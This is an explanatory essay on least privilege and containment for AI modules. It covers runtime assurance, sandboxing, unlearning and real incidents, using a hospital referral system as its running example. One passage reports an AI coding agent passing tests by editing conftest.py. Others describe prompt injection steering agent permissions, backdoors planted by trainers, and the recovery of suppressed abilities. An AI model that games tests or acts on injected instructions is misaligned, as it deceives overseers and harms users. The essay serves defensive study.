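A module that steers a machine can cause harm faster than a person can approve its commands, so engineers often use the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler one proved safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes commands, which reach the machine only while a separate check permits it.

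The check relies on a set of recoverable states. As *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it, a state is recoverable if the safe controller can take over there and keep the machine safe from then on. Let R be this set. The decision module can then use the following rule:

Accept a command only if every state the machine could reach before the next check is in R. Otherwise, switch to the safe controller.

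If the machine starts in R, this rule keeps it there, whatever commands the learned controller proposes.

Suppose the hospital has a delivery cart whose safe controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared. At speed v, the cart needs v²/2 metres to stop, so at 2 metres per second it needs 2 metres. The decision module checks commands twice a second and adds a margin of 0.2 metres, so at this speed the cart must stay at least 2.2 metres from any obstacle.

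The cart is 3.4 metres from a closed door when the learned controller proposes to continue at 2 metres per second. Half a second later the cart would be 2.4 metres away, so the decision module accepts. The controller then proposes the same command again. This would bring the cart to 1.4 metres, so the decision module rejects it and brakes, and the cart stops 0.4 metres from the door. If the decision module had waited until the cart was 1.4 metres away to brake, it would have hit the door at about 1.1 metres per second, even with the brakes fully on.

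The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If a wet floor halved the braking force, the cart would need 4 metres to stop and would hit the door despite the rule. The proof also assumes that the learned controller can't alter the distance sensor, the brakes or the decision module. Even if these assumptions hold, the rule wouldn't prevent the controller from delivering the medicine to the wrong ward.

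*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in aircraft. Auto GCAS, a system for avoiding collisions with the ground, has a safe controller that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. The main controller can be a human pilot, since the method doesn't depend on what proposes the commands.

Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the module. In the traditional design, the safe controller stays in charge permanently, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). Phan and colleagues instead return control to the neural network and retrain it to avoid the same mistake. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) waits until the machine has settled before returning control. If the hospital suspects that someone has tampered with the module, it should keep the safe controller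 in charge until it has investigated.

A cautious estimate of R makes the machine less useful because the safe controller takes over too often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes this problem in quick checks that rely on calculations made in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) instead check the safety of commands while the machine is running. They don't need to prove the backup controller safe beforehand, so it can be a neural network too. In their F-16 case study, the aircraft avoided collisions even though the neural networks sometimes proposed unsafe commands.

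The controller for an infusion pump should limit the total dose over time as well as each individual dose, because ten permitted doses in an hour can be as dangerous as one forbidden dose.

### Usefulness and permissions that vary by task

The main objection to tight outputs is that they waste a general model's abilities. People use language models because they can explain, write and adapt, and a model that can only return one of 16 codes does none of that. The bug-fixing agent showed that the losses are measurable. Nikolić and colleagues' agent couldn't report what new feature a user was requesting, because doing so required a sentence. *Twin Agent* (2026) adds that planning in advance works poorly for long tasks such as software engineering, because the agent has to keep revising its strategy as it learns more.

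One reply is that permissions can change with the task, so a model can do many things overall but few at any moment. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for managing software projects, to say that the work is done. The agent only needs access to that issue and its comment box.

If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but its prompt now contains comments from strangers. If a model chooses the new permissions after reading those comments, an attacker may influence the choice. Starting again with an empty prompt is safe but loses the earlier work. NCC Group suggests reducing the agent's permissions according to the least trusted data it has read. In L3M, an agent can give tasks to other agents but can't start an agent with more permissions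 than its own.

Another response is to require strict types by default but allow exceptions. When Nikolić and colleagues let their agent request free text, with the user approving each passage, it completed as many GitLab tasks as an unprotected agent. This protects against attacks only if users notice malicious passages.

The hospital can avoid most of these problems because it knows its tasks in advance. If doctors want written summaries, it can add a second module that reads one letter and returns text for a doctor's screen, with no tools and no connection to the queues. The referral module can still be limited to its 16 codes. A compromised summary module could still mislead a doctor, so the screen should show the original letter beside the summary.

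## Restricting what the model itself has learned

A general language model that sorts referral letters can also write software, discuss chemistry and translate poems. The hospital's sandbox and its 16 codes stop a compromised model from using those abilities, but they remain in the model's weights. Some researchers propose treating knowledge and ability as privileges too, and withholding whatever the job doesn't require.

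### Training data hidden in a model

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) was an early call for restricting what a model has learned. It considers an organisation that trains a model on private data using someone else's code. The organisation runs the code with no network connection, then erases everything except the finished model. The code's author sees nothing until the organisation publishes the model or lets people query it, so the model is, in Lampson's terms, a legitimate channel out of the sandbox.

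A model's weights can hide a large amount of its training data. In one model that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 categories, each weight was a 32-bit number, and most of those bits barely affected accuracy. Malicious code could overwrite the last 22 bits of each of the 2.6 million weights with compressed training documents. This provided 57 million bits, enough for 70% of the training documents, and the model remained 80.6% accurate.

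A second attack worked even when the malicious code's author could only send the model inputs and see its answers. The code added made-up images to the training data of a model that classified faces as male or female. Each made-up image's label stored one bit of a real photograph, and the model memorized the labels. The code's author could later submit the same images and read the bits from the model's answers. With 170,000 made-up images, Song and colleagues recovered recognizable copies of 17 photographs, while the model's accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

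Restricting each answer to one bit gave little protection because the author could ask many questions. If the hospital used untrusted code to train its module on old letters, someone who could submit new letters and see the codes it returned could extract the contents of the old ones four bits at a time. The hospital should therefore also limit how many letters each sender can submit.

An owner can destroy data hidden in the last bits of a model's parameters by replacing those bits with random ones, but this doesn't remove memorized labels. Smaller models memorized less while doing their main task about equally well. Song and colleagues concluded that machine learning needs its own principle of least privilege, under which a model captures only what its task requires. They left open how to define or enforce it.

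### The limits of least-privilege learning

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, defined least-privilege learning and proved that the definition is hard to satisfy. They studied services in which a user's device runs the first part of a model and sends the resulting list of numbers, called a representation, to a provider. Earlier researchers had hoped to train models whose representations would reveal only what the task required.

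Let X be the user's data, Y the correct label, Z the representation and S any other fact about the user. The provider is supposed to learn Y, so it also learns whatever Y reveals about S. Stadler and colleagues call this the fundamental leakage. A representation satisfies least privilege with parameter γ if, for every possible S,

Pr[guess S from Z and Y] ≤ 2^γ × Pr[guess S from Y alone],

where each probability is that of the best possible guesser being right. If γ is zero, the representation reveals nothing beyond the label.

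The theorem assumes that every label is possible for every input, for instance because people sometimes disagree about the right one. It then limits how useful the representation can be:

log₂(Pr[guess Y from Z] / Pr[guess Y without Z]) ≤ γ.

If a representation makes the provider twice as likely to guess the label, it must also make the provider at least twice as likely to guess some other fact.

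For example, suppose a clinic has sent ten patients to cardiology and ten to orthopaedics. Nine of the cardiology patients have chest pain and one has knee pain, while the numbers are reversed in orthopaedics. If Z is the patient's symptom, knowing Z raises the accuracy of guessing the department from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8.

Let S be the patient's identity. A provider that knows only the department has a one in ten chance of picking the right patient. If it also knows the symptom, its chance rises to one in nine for the common symptom and to certainty for the rare one. On average, it is right 20% of the time, twice as often as without the symptom. Adding noise reduces this leak but also makes the symptom less useful. If Z gives the wrong symptom a quarter of the time, the provider identifies the patient 15% of the time but guesses the department with only 70% accuracy.

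In the proof, the representation is computed from the input X alone, so it can't reveal more about the label Y than the most it could reveal about X. If every label is possible for every input, learning Y never rules out an input, so it doesn't lower that maximum. The representation's leak beyond the label is therefore at least as large as its usefulness, meaning how much it reveals about Y.

Stadler and colleagues tested this on face photographs with 12 attributes, such as smiling and pale skin. They trained a network to recognise one attribute, then trained an attacker to guess the others from the network's last layer. For every task, the attacker's gain on at least one other attribute exceeded the network's gain on its own task. A network trained to detect smiles, for example, helped reveal whether the person was white. When they trained each network to hide the attribute that leaked most,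 another attribute leaked instead. They found the same trade-off in hospital discharge records from Texas.

The theorem rules out a representation that is useful for predicting an uncertain label and also safe against every possible inference. An owner may still be able to hide one chosen attribute. The theorem also doesn't apply when the input completely determines the label, because the device can compute the label and send only that. The hospital can do this if it defines the label as the code its module computes rather than the department a doctor would have chosen.

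The result concerns what a representation reveals about a person, so it doesn't show that any model that knows medicine must also know how to write software.

### Nested Least-Privilege Networks

*No More, No Less* describes a way to restrict a model's abilities separately for each request. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying numbers by weight matrices. A Nested Least-Privilege Network replaces a matrix W with the product of two others, B and A, and uses only part of each:

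W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g,

where bᵢ is the i-th column of B and aᵢ is the i-th row of A. The setting g is the privilege level. Each term adds at most one independent direction in which the layer's output can vary, and the number of such directions is the matrix's rank. Lowering g therefore leaves the layer with a narrower range of outputs. Anything the layer can compute at one level, it can also compute at a higher one.

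Cutting terms from a finished model ruins it, so the researchers retrained the new matrices, using both the full rank and a random lower rank at each step.

They set four requirements for such a model:

- The operator can set the privilege level precisely and reverse the change.
- A lower level restricts the model's internal calculations.
- Performance changes predictably with the level, so the operator can choose a suitable trade-off.
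- The level affects some tasks more than others.

The table shows how cutting the rank to a sixteenth of its maximum changed three small models' accuracy on simple puzzles about strings of characters.

| Model | Checking brackets | Comparing lengths | Finding a substring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% to 92% | 99% to 71% | 100% to 78% |
| Pythia-1B | 99% to 87% | 99% to 96% | 100% to 76% |
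| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% to 98% | 100% to 96% | 100% to 97% |

Rank is a poor guide to what a model can do, since Llama lost almost no ability at lower rank. An operator who lowers the rank has to test whether an unwanted ability is gone.

The operator can also let the level vary, starting low and raising it when the model's confidence in its answer is low. On the substring task, Pythia reached 89% accuracy this way while using an average of 14% of the full rank. This is a weak security rule, because an attacker who writes the input can obtain a higher level by deliberately making the input difficult.

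To suppress particular subjects, the researchers searched for combinations of layers to restrict in the Qwen model. The search rewarded lower scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, and penalized drops of more than one percentage point in the other subjects, which were computer science, mathematics and physics. It found many combinations that worked, but wider side effects are largely untested. The hospital couldn't use this restriction, because a module that reads medical letters needs some biology.

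Another experiment tested whether a low rank removes an ability or only hides it. The researchers told Pythia to write a poem about the moon instead of solving the bracket puzzle. At high ranks, a simple classifier could still read the right answer from the model's internal calculations. At ranks of 64 or less, it did little better than guessing. This is good evidence that the model had stopped calculating the answer, at least in a form a simple classifier could detect. But the model still contained the full matrices, and the researchers warn that further training or cleverly chosen prompts might recover suppressed abilities.

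### Limits inside a compromised module

These restrictions help only if the compromise leaves them in place. The privilege level is a number in the serving software, and the complete matrices have to stay available so that the operator can raise the level. An intruder who controls that software can raise it too. But to open a network connection that the kernel blocks, the intruder would also need to find a flaw in the kernel.

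A dishonest trainer could also get around the restriction by placing a backdoor in the first few terms of each matrix, which the model uses at almost every level. The owner would then have to detect the backdoor, which is difficult for the reasons described earlier, whereas the forwarding program rejects an invalid code whatever the weights contain.

The backdoor may not need any of the suppressed abilities. The module only has to recognise cancer to send suspected cases to the wrong department, and its job already requires that, so removing its knowledge of chemistry does not change the worst case.

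To check an internal restriction, the hospital also has to show that no input will bring out the forbidden ability, because it can't just read a list of privileges. Least privilege was supposed to avoid this kind of negative requirement.

Restricting what a model has learned is more useful when the danger lies in what it writes. Neither a sandbox nor a rule that accepts any text distinguishes a harmless paragraph from instructions for making a poison. Removing the model's knowledge of how to make poisons would reduce the harm a public chatbot could do if someone got past its other safeguards, but it would do little for a module that can return only 16 codes.

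### Small and narrow models

One option is to use a model that never had many abilities. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) argue that narrow models may have fewer dangerous abilities and be easier to understand and verify. They also identify two obstacles to building good narrow models.

One obstacle is that a narrow skill may require broad training. Michaud and colleagues trained networks to tell whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string was odd or even. Four easy versions of the task used four positions each, and a hard version used all 16. Within two billion examples, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard version when the training data included every version, but none did when it included only the hard one. Michaud and colleagues describe the task as fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad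 collection of text.

The other obstacle is that a network's skills often share neurons. Michaud and colleagues removed the neurons that mattered least for one skill, but a little more training could often bring back part of an unwanted skill. Adding a training penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero solved this on the artificial task. They also cut down a Llama model to specialise it in Python code. After some retraining, it made little difference whether they had removed the least useful parts or random ones. They didn't test whether the smaller models had lost their other abilities.

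The hospital might do well with a simple classifier that counts words and can't write text or follow instructions. Song and colleagues' newsgroup model was of this type, but at 80.6% accuracy it would misroute about 970 of the hospital's 5,000 letters a day. It also had room for someone to hide most of its training documents in it, so a model built for a narrow purpose can still contain other information.

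Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, tried to make general models forget everything except medicine. They trained each model to answer medical questions while making its predictions on other text close to random. In the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) fell from 27–29% to at most 0.3%. Accuracy fell from 50.6% to 47.5% on medical multiple-choice questions and from 71.3% to 0.4% on school mathematics problems.

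The model forgot some subjects less than others. It still answered 47.9% of easy science questions correctly, almost twice the rate expected from guessing, probably because some of them resembled medical questions. A blank network trained only on the medical examples never learned to produce ordinary language.

### Recovering suppressed abilities

The forgetting in Exclusive Unlearning was also easy to undo. After Sasaki and colleagues further trained one of their models on 400 ordinary examples, attacks succeeded about 40% of the time. They concluded that the method had suppressed the harmful abilities without fully erasing them, and they recommend it only for models that nobody will train further.

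Other methods have the same weakness. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which brief further training, or supplying the beginning of an answer, restored suppressed knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that training on harmless examples without the forgotten facts can be enough if their wording follows the same pattern.

Better methods slow the recovery. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes one such method. After models were retrained on 100 examples for 100 steps, their accuracy on questions about hazardous biology was 58.4%, compared with 64.5% for another method. Both scores are still far above the 25% expected from guessing. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) suggests that much longer training can produce deeper forgetting. In its experiments on artificial grammars, networks at first relearned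 most suppressed rules much faster than a new network could learn them, but this advantage eventually disappeared as training continued.

Knowledge that a model never learned is harder to instill by retraining than knowledge it was made to forget is to restore. In a test in *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), models that had supposedly forgotten some documents began to reproduce them after retraining on a small sample, while a model that had never seen the documents still reproduced them poorly. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text about biological threats from the training data preserved general knowledge and gave strong protection against later retraining.

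Finding all the text to remove is difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that accurate labels are hard to obtain at this scale, and examines ways to confine unwanted knowledge to particular weights that a developer can then delete. *DETER* (2026) instead tries to suppress learning of a subject during the original training, so that adding it later takes more retraining.

Filtering the training data is the most durable of these restrictions because an intruder can't restore missing knowledge just by changing a setting. The intruder could still supply that knowledge by loading different weights or putting it in a prompt. The hospital would also have to trust whoever filtered the data.

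Keeping the weights fixed prevents relearning, but an intruder in the serving software with enough computing power and a few hundred examples could retrain the copy in memory. If the stored weights are read-only, a nightly restart from a clean copy of the software would undo those changes.

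## What tests and incidents show about damage

The loss figures for the hospital's sandbox came from made-up numbers because real ones are scarce. An attack that a sandbox stops seldom makes the news, and a company whose sandbox failed rarely publishes what the attacker could reach. Researchers have tested their own systems, but against attacks they picked themselves. FreePart contained the attacks on all 18 flaws tested, and MOAT detected all 31 exploits.

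A fairer method is to collect every serious flaw found in one kind of software over a fixed period, then work out how many would have had their damage contained by a more restricted design. Researchers have done this for web browsers and Linux.

### Browser flaws and Chromium's sandbox

In 2008 most browsers ran as a single program with all the user's permissions, so a flaw in the code that displays images could give a malicious website access to the user's files. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes how Chromium split the browser in two. The rendering engine reads web pages, runs their scripts and draws the result. It runs in a sandbox and can reach files and the network only through the other part, the browser kernel. In the hospital's design, the module corresponds to the rendering engine and the forwarding program to the browser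 kernel.

The researchers, who worked for Google at the time, collected all 129 security flaws patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari between July 2007 and July 2008. They worked out which part of Chromium each flaw would have affected.

| | Rendering engine | Browser kernel | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 87 | 33 | 9 | 129 |
| Flaws that let an attacker run code | 38 | 11 | 5 | 54 |

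Chromium's designers built its sandbox to limit the damage from flaws that let an attacker run code. Of 54 such flaws, 38 (70%) would have been inside the sandbox. An attacker who used one of those 38 would have needed another flaw to install lasting malware, record what the user typed in other programs or read the user's files.

More sandboxing would have done little about the 11 flaws in the browser kernel that let attackers run code. Eight of them arose because the browser passed the operating system input it hadn't checked properly, and some part of a browser has to make requests to the operating system. In the hospital, the forwarding program has the equivalent job. It compares each reply with the list of 16 codes, which prevents a kind of attack that a stronger sandbox around the module wouldn't.

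The 70% figure also covers only some kinds of harm. An intruder in the rendering engine could still read the cookies and saved passwords for every website, fetch pages from inside a company's network, or display a convincing copy of a bank's site. Chromium's designers accepted this because stricter limits would have broken many existing websites.

Chromium's sandbox limited the damage from a flaw that the developers discovered only after building the sandbox. The rendering engine's XML parser would fetch any file or web address that a document mentioned. When the developers tested a malicious page, the browser kernel blocked access to a file on the user's disk but fetched pages from other websites, because the rendering engine was allowed to request web pages but not local files.

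Google's engineers analysed 912 serious bugs in released versions of Chrome since 2015 and traced about 70% of them to memory errors. TechSpot's *Google says 70 percent of serious security bugs are memory safety issues* reports that sandboxing had kept Google only just ahead of attackers and was reaching its limits.

### Critical flaws in Linux

Chromium's sandbox relies on the operating system, as the hospital's does. Linux keeps its drivers, file storage and networking inside the kernel, so a flaw in any of them can give an attacker control of the whole machine. A microkernel moves these services into separate processes, each with only the permissions it needs. One microkernel, seL4, has about 9,000 lines of code, compared with 26 million for Linux in 2018.

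Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, examined all 115 Linux flaws rated "critical" as of late 2017. They imagined an operating system that did everything Linux does but used seL4, running an important, bug-free program that needed access to the network, stored files and the display. For each flaw, two of the researchers independently judged what an attacker could still do to that program, and the third settled any disagreement. Three flaws had too little documentation to classify.

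| Effect on the important program | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, with any microkernel | 33 | 29% |
| None, if the microkernel has a proof of correctness | 12 | 11% |
| It loses a service, such as networking | 19 | 17% |
| An attacker can read or change some of its data | 43 | 38% |
| As bad as before | 5 | 4% |

Biggs and colleagues emphasise that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical. That figure includes the 43 flaws that still expose or corrupt data, and a hospital would consider a leak of patients' letters serious even if the attacker never controlled the machine. The first three rows, which total 57%, are a better guide for the hospital. The researchers estimate the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points.

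The comparison favours the microkernel by assuming a program that encrypts and signs its data wherever that would help, which few real programs do. Heiser also helped create seL4, and the ratings involve judgement. The paper's discussion of one file-system flaw concludes that if the program encrypts its files, an attacker could only cut off access to them, but the full list of results rates the same flaw as also exposing and altering data. This inconsistency barely affects the totals, but it shows how much a rating can depend on the program's own precautions.

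The extra boundaries add little delay. A request to a separate service and its reply typically take 500 to 800 processor cycles, a fraction of a microsecond. But a small kernel can still have serious flaws. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that researchers have found critical flaws in three commercial systems based on microkernels: QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx.

### How far the counts apply to AI modules

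The browser study applies best to intrusions into serving software because this software, like a rendering engine, is large and processes complicated data from strangers. Chromium's sandbox was meant to contain attacks like the one that used a malformed image against vLLM.

Neither study covers backdoors in a model's weights, because a backdoor isn't a mistake in the code. The closest comparison is a compromised rendering engine that displays a fake bank page, a harm that Barth and colleagues left out of their count. A module that returns the wrong department code does the same sort of damage.

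The percentages give the share of known flaws that a barrier would have surrounded. They also can't be used as the chance that a sandbox holds, because they don't account for flaws in the barrier or attackers who combine several flaws. Each flaw counts once, no matter how often, if ever, criminals used it. To estimate q, the chance of failure in the expected-loss formula, the hospital would need to know how often real intruders escaped the sandbox.

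The Linux study supports moving a GPU driver out of the kernel, but one of its examples shows why this may not be enough. One of the five flaws that a microkernel wouldn't help with was in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needed access to a shared hardware connection, which an attacker could use to replace the software that starts the phone and so gain control before any kernel was running. For a similar reason, a GPU driver outside the kernel would still need an IOMMU.

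Past flaws may also be a poor guide to future attacks, because AI models have become good at getting past barriers. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help.

### The Binance theft

The largest recent loss involving an AI tool occurred at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, on October 29, 2026. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's incident report:

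1. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool containing malware. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were and what they did.
2. In September, the attackers offered another engineer a job at a company that didn't exist. After several interviews, they sent a coding test that contained malware.
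3. On October 20, they used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers.
4. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals. Within four minutes, they had taken 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets, and they then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

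After the attackers broke in another way, the AI tool helped them get from one engineer's computer to the systems of two others. Constantin doesn't say what the tool had permission to do, so it's hard to know how much fewer permissions would have helped. If it could run commands on other people's systems, removing that permission would have blocked this route. If it could only search internal documents, the attackers may have found a password or useful instructions, and Binance should have kept those documents out of its reach. In either case, the attackers might have managed without the tool. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, argues that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

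The signing service mattered more to the size of the loss. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. The attackers didn't need the keys, because the service signed the withdrawals they submitted. OpenSSH's monitor protects its secret key in the same way. This design prevents an intruder from signing anything after losing access, but it doesn't limit what the intruder can get signed before then.

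A limit on withdrawals would have reduced the loss however the attackers got in. Suppose the service had refused to sign more than $100 million an hour without approval from a second person on a separate system, and Binance had taken five hours to notice the theft. The attackers would have stolen at most $500 million, less than a tenth of the actual amount. These numbers are invented, and a real limit would delay some customers' large withdrawals. The hospital could similarly limit how many letters its module sends to one department in an hour.

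By November 3, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. That reduced the final loss, but it depended on tracing the assets after the theft and was unrelated to the attackers' permissions.

### Malicious models and exposed servers

The fake Qwen2 model on Hugging Face is a simpler case, because blocking the network connection alone would have stopped it. Its download count doesn't show how many people opened the file or what they lost.

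The attacks on exposed AI servers and gateways that Gund and Maniath reported are harder to prevent by removing permissions. A gateway needs credentials for the models it forwards requests to, so a sandbox can't withhold them. But the owner can give the gateway its own credentials, with a spending limit, and keep all other passwords off the machine. Cryptocurrency mining needs computing power, which any module that runs a model must have. But mining earns the attacker nothing unless the results can leave the machine, so a module with no network connection is a poor target.

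| Incident | Entry point | Permissions the attacker gained | Known harm | What a smaller grant would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | Malware in a coding test | An engineer's access, use of an AI tool, then credentials for the signing service | About $6.3 billion stolen | Most of the loss, if the signing service had an hourly limit |
| Fake Qwen2 model | A model file that ran code | Those of the program that opened it | Remote control of the computer | The connection to the attacker |
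| Exposed AI systems | Servers or gateways open to the internet | Stored credentials, computing power and a network connection | Stolen credentials and cryptocurrency mining | Theft of unrelated credentials, and profitable mining |

These cases show that the same kind of entry can lead to very different losses. A malicious file on an engineer's computer led to a theft of billions because the attackers needed only a few more steps to reach a service that could move the money. The cases can't show how often least privilege works, since people publish incidents mainly when something has gone wrong.

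### When a limit exists only on paper

Some organisations set sensible limits that have no effect. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Amazon that creates sandboxes for training AI coding agents, and that created 3.1 million of them during two weeks in October. Each sandbox is a pod, the unit in which the container-management system Kubernetes runs programs. Some pods were labelled as unable to make outgoing connections, but all six that the team tested reached the internet.

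The label was only text. A separate program had to install the network rules, and only a modified version of that program did so. All six failures had this cause, which shows how a single mistake can disable every copy of a barrier at once. Because they shared a cause, they don't indicate how often such labels are wrong in general. In the hospital example, even a one-in-ten chance that the sandbox was never switched on would raise the expected loss from $5,475 to about $14,900 a year.

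Amazon's software now applies the label only if it also installs the rules. Before a grading sandbox tests an agent's work, a small program inside it checks that its network access, memory limit and other settings are as intended. Before the first letter arrives, the hospital should likewise run a test program with the module's permissions that tries to open a connection, read a file outside its folder and change the stored weights. If any attempt succeeds, the forwarding program should send no letters. The hospital should repeat the test after each update, because an update can remove a rule without causing any visible problem.

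In another check, the team found that the sandboxes blocked outgoing traffic but still accepted incoming connections, so an unrelated pod could connect to them and run commands. An intruder could have used this to alter a grading sandbox and change the reward that the model learned from. Each sandbox now requires its own secret token for every request except health checks, and a second set of rules limits which machines can connect.

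Applying both sets of network rules raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. The hospital wouldn't notice an extra 1.5 seconds at a nightly restart. Across 3.1 million sandboxes, the delay would total about 1,300 hours, though many sandboxes start at the same time. Blocking outgoing connections also changed the test verdicts for 11 of 500 reference solutions to programming problems.

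The team acknowledges that code written by the model still runs as the superuser inside its container, shares a kernel with other pods and has no system-call filter. gVisor would strengthen protection against kernel attacks, but it only partly supports the type of network rule that blocks outgoing traffic. Adding it could therefore weaken the network protection, so the hospital should rerun its tests whenever it adds a layer.

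Chromium's original sandbox had a similar gap on Windows. It relied on Windows to check permissions whenever the rendering engine opened a file. Many USB sticks used FAT32, a format that doesn't store permissions, so Windows skipped the check and a compromised rendering engine could read and change everything on the stick.

### Excess permissions, shared credentials and indirect routes

Even an enforced limit fails if it allows too much. Owners often grant extra permissions so that existing software keeps working. Chromium originally ran plug-ins outside the sandbox with all the user's permissions, because plug-ins such as the Flash player were built to use the webcam and write to the disk. An attacker who found a flaw in a plug-in didn't have to escape from the sandbox. The hospital would make the same mistake if it isolated its language model but let an old document converter run with an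 administrator's permissions.

Exceptions for emergencies can have the same effect. One part of Sandman limits how many sandboxes can exist and how quickly they are created. When that part reported an error, other programs created sandboxes directly, without either limit. In one experiment, this happened for 4.3% of gradings. The limits were meant to prevent overload, not attacks, but a security check with such a fallback would break the principle of complete mediation, because an attacker could avoid the check by causing the error.

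Sharing credentials weakens the separation between modules. If two modules use the same database password, an intruder in either one gets the permissions of both, and the database's records don't show which module made a request. Many cloud servers also run a metadata service, which can give credentials to any program on the machine that requests them. Sandman's outgoing network rules block access to this service, but pods without those rules can still reach it. Sandman's pods also don't receive the credentials that Kubernetes can give to programs for controlling other pods.

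An attacker can also use a permitted service to get around a restriction. Chromium's sandbox was supposed to protect the user's computer from the web, but it let the rendering engine act on any website. *"The Web/Local" Boundary Is Fuzzy* argues that services such as Dropbox and Google Drive undermine this separation because they connect websites to the user's computer. For example, an intruder who controlled the rendering engine might add a file to the user's Dropbox through its website, and Dropbox could then copy it to the disk. The sandbox would have stopped the engine from writing that file directly.

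During training, an AI agent at Amazon bypassed a software project's tests by using a file it was allowed to edit. It had permission to edit the project's files so that it could fix bugs, but one of them, conftest.py, affected how the tests ran. Before grading the agent's work, the researchers now restore the official tests and exclude test-configuration files from the changes they collect.

To find indirect routes, the hospital should list every program that reads what the module can write, then every program that acts on those programs' output. The referral queues might feed a system that books appointments and cancels any that clash. A wrong department code could then cause that system to cancel a patient's existing appointment, although neither the module nor the forwarding program has permission to cancel anything.

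### Official guidance

Government agencies recommend many of these limits. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes least privilege in its standard set for all but the lowest-risk US federal systems. In 2024, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in other countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which advises organisations to run models in hardened containers or virtual machines and to use allowlists in their firewalls.

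*Baseline Security Controls*, published by the US research organisation RAND, makes more specific recommendations. For AI in products that outsiders use, it recommends giving each application its own access token and restricting the model to the minimum privileges it needs. It also recommends tools that check how containers are set up and what they do while running. Such tools might have caught Amazon's ineffective labels. For internal systems, it recommends restricting a language model's access to networks, internal services and other programs' interfaces. That advice would apply to a tool like the one at Binance.

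RAND's list of controls for internal systems in operation doesn't include the container checks, although an internal system can fail in the same way. A hospital that follows the guidance should therefore add its own tests of what the module can reach.

RAND explains why each control should help but gives no figures on how many organisations use it or how much damage it prevents. The closest figure on adoption is Mysterium's count of exposed AI endpoints with an authentication gate, but that doesn't show what an intruder could do after getting in.

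Measuring how much restrictions reduce damage would require comparing similar intrusions into modules with different permissions. Incident reports could provide the data if companies described what the compromised software was allowed to do, as well as how the attackers got in. Companies would also need to report intrusions that a sandbox contained, because leaving those out would make sandboxes look less effective than they are.
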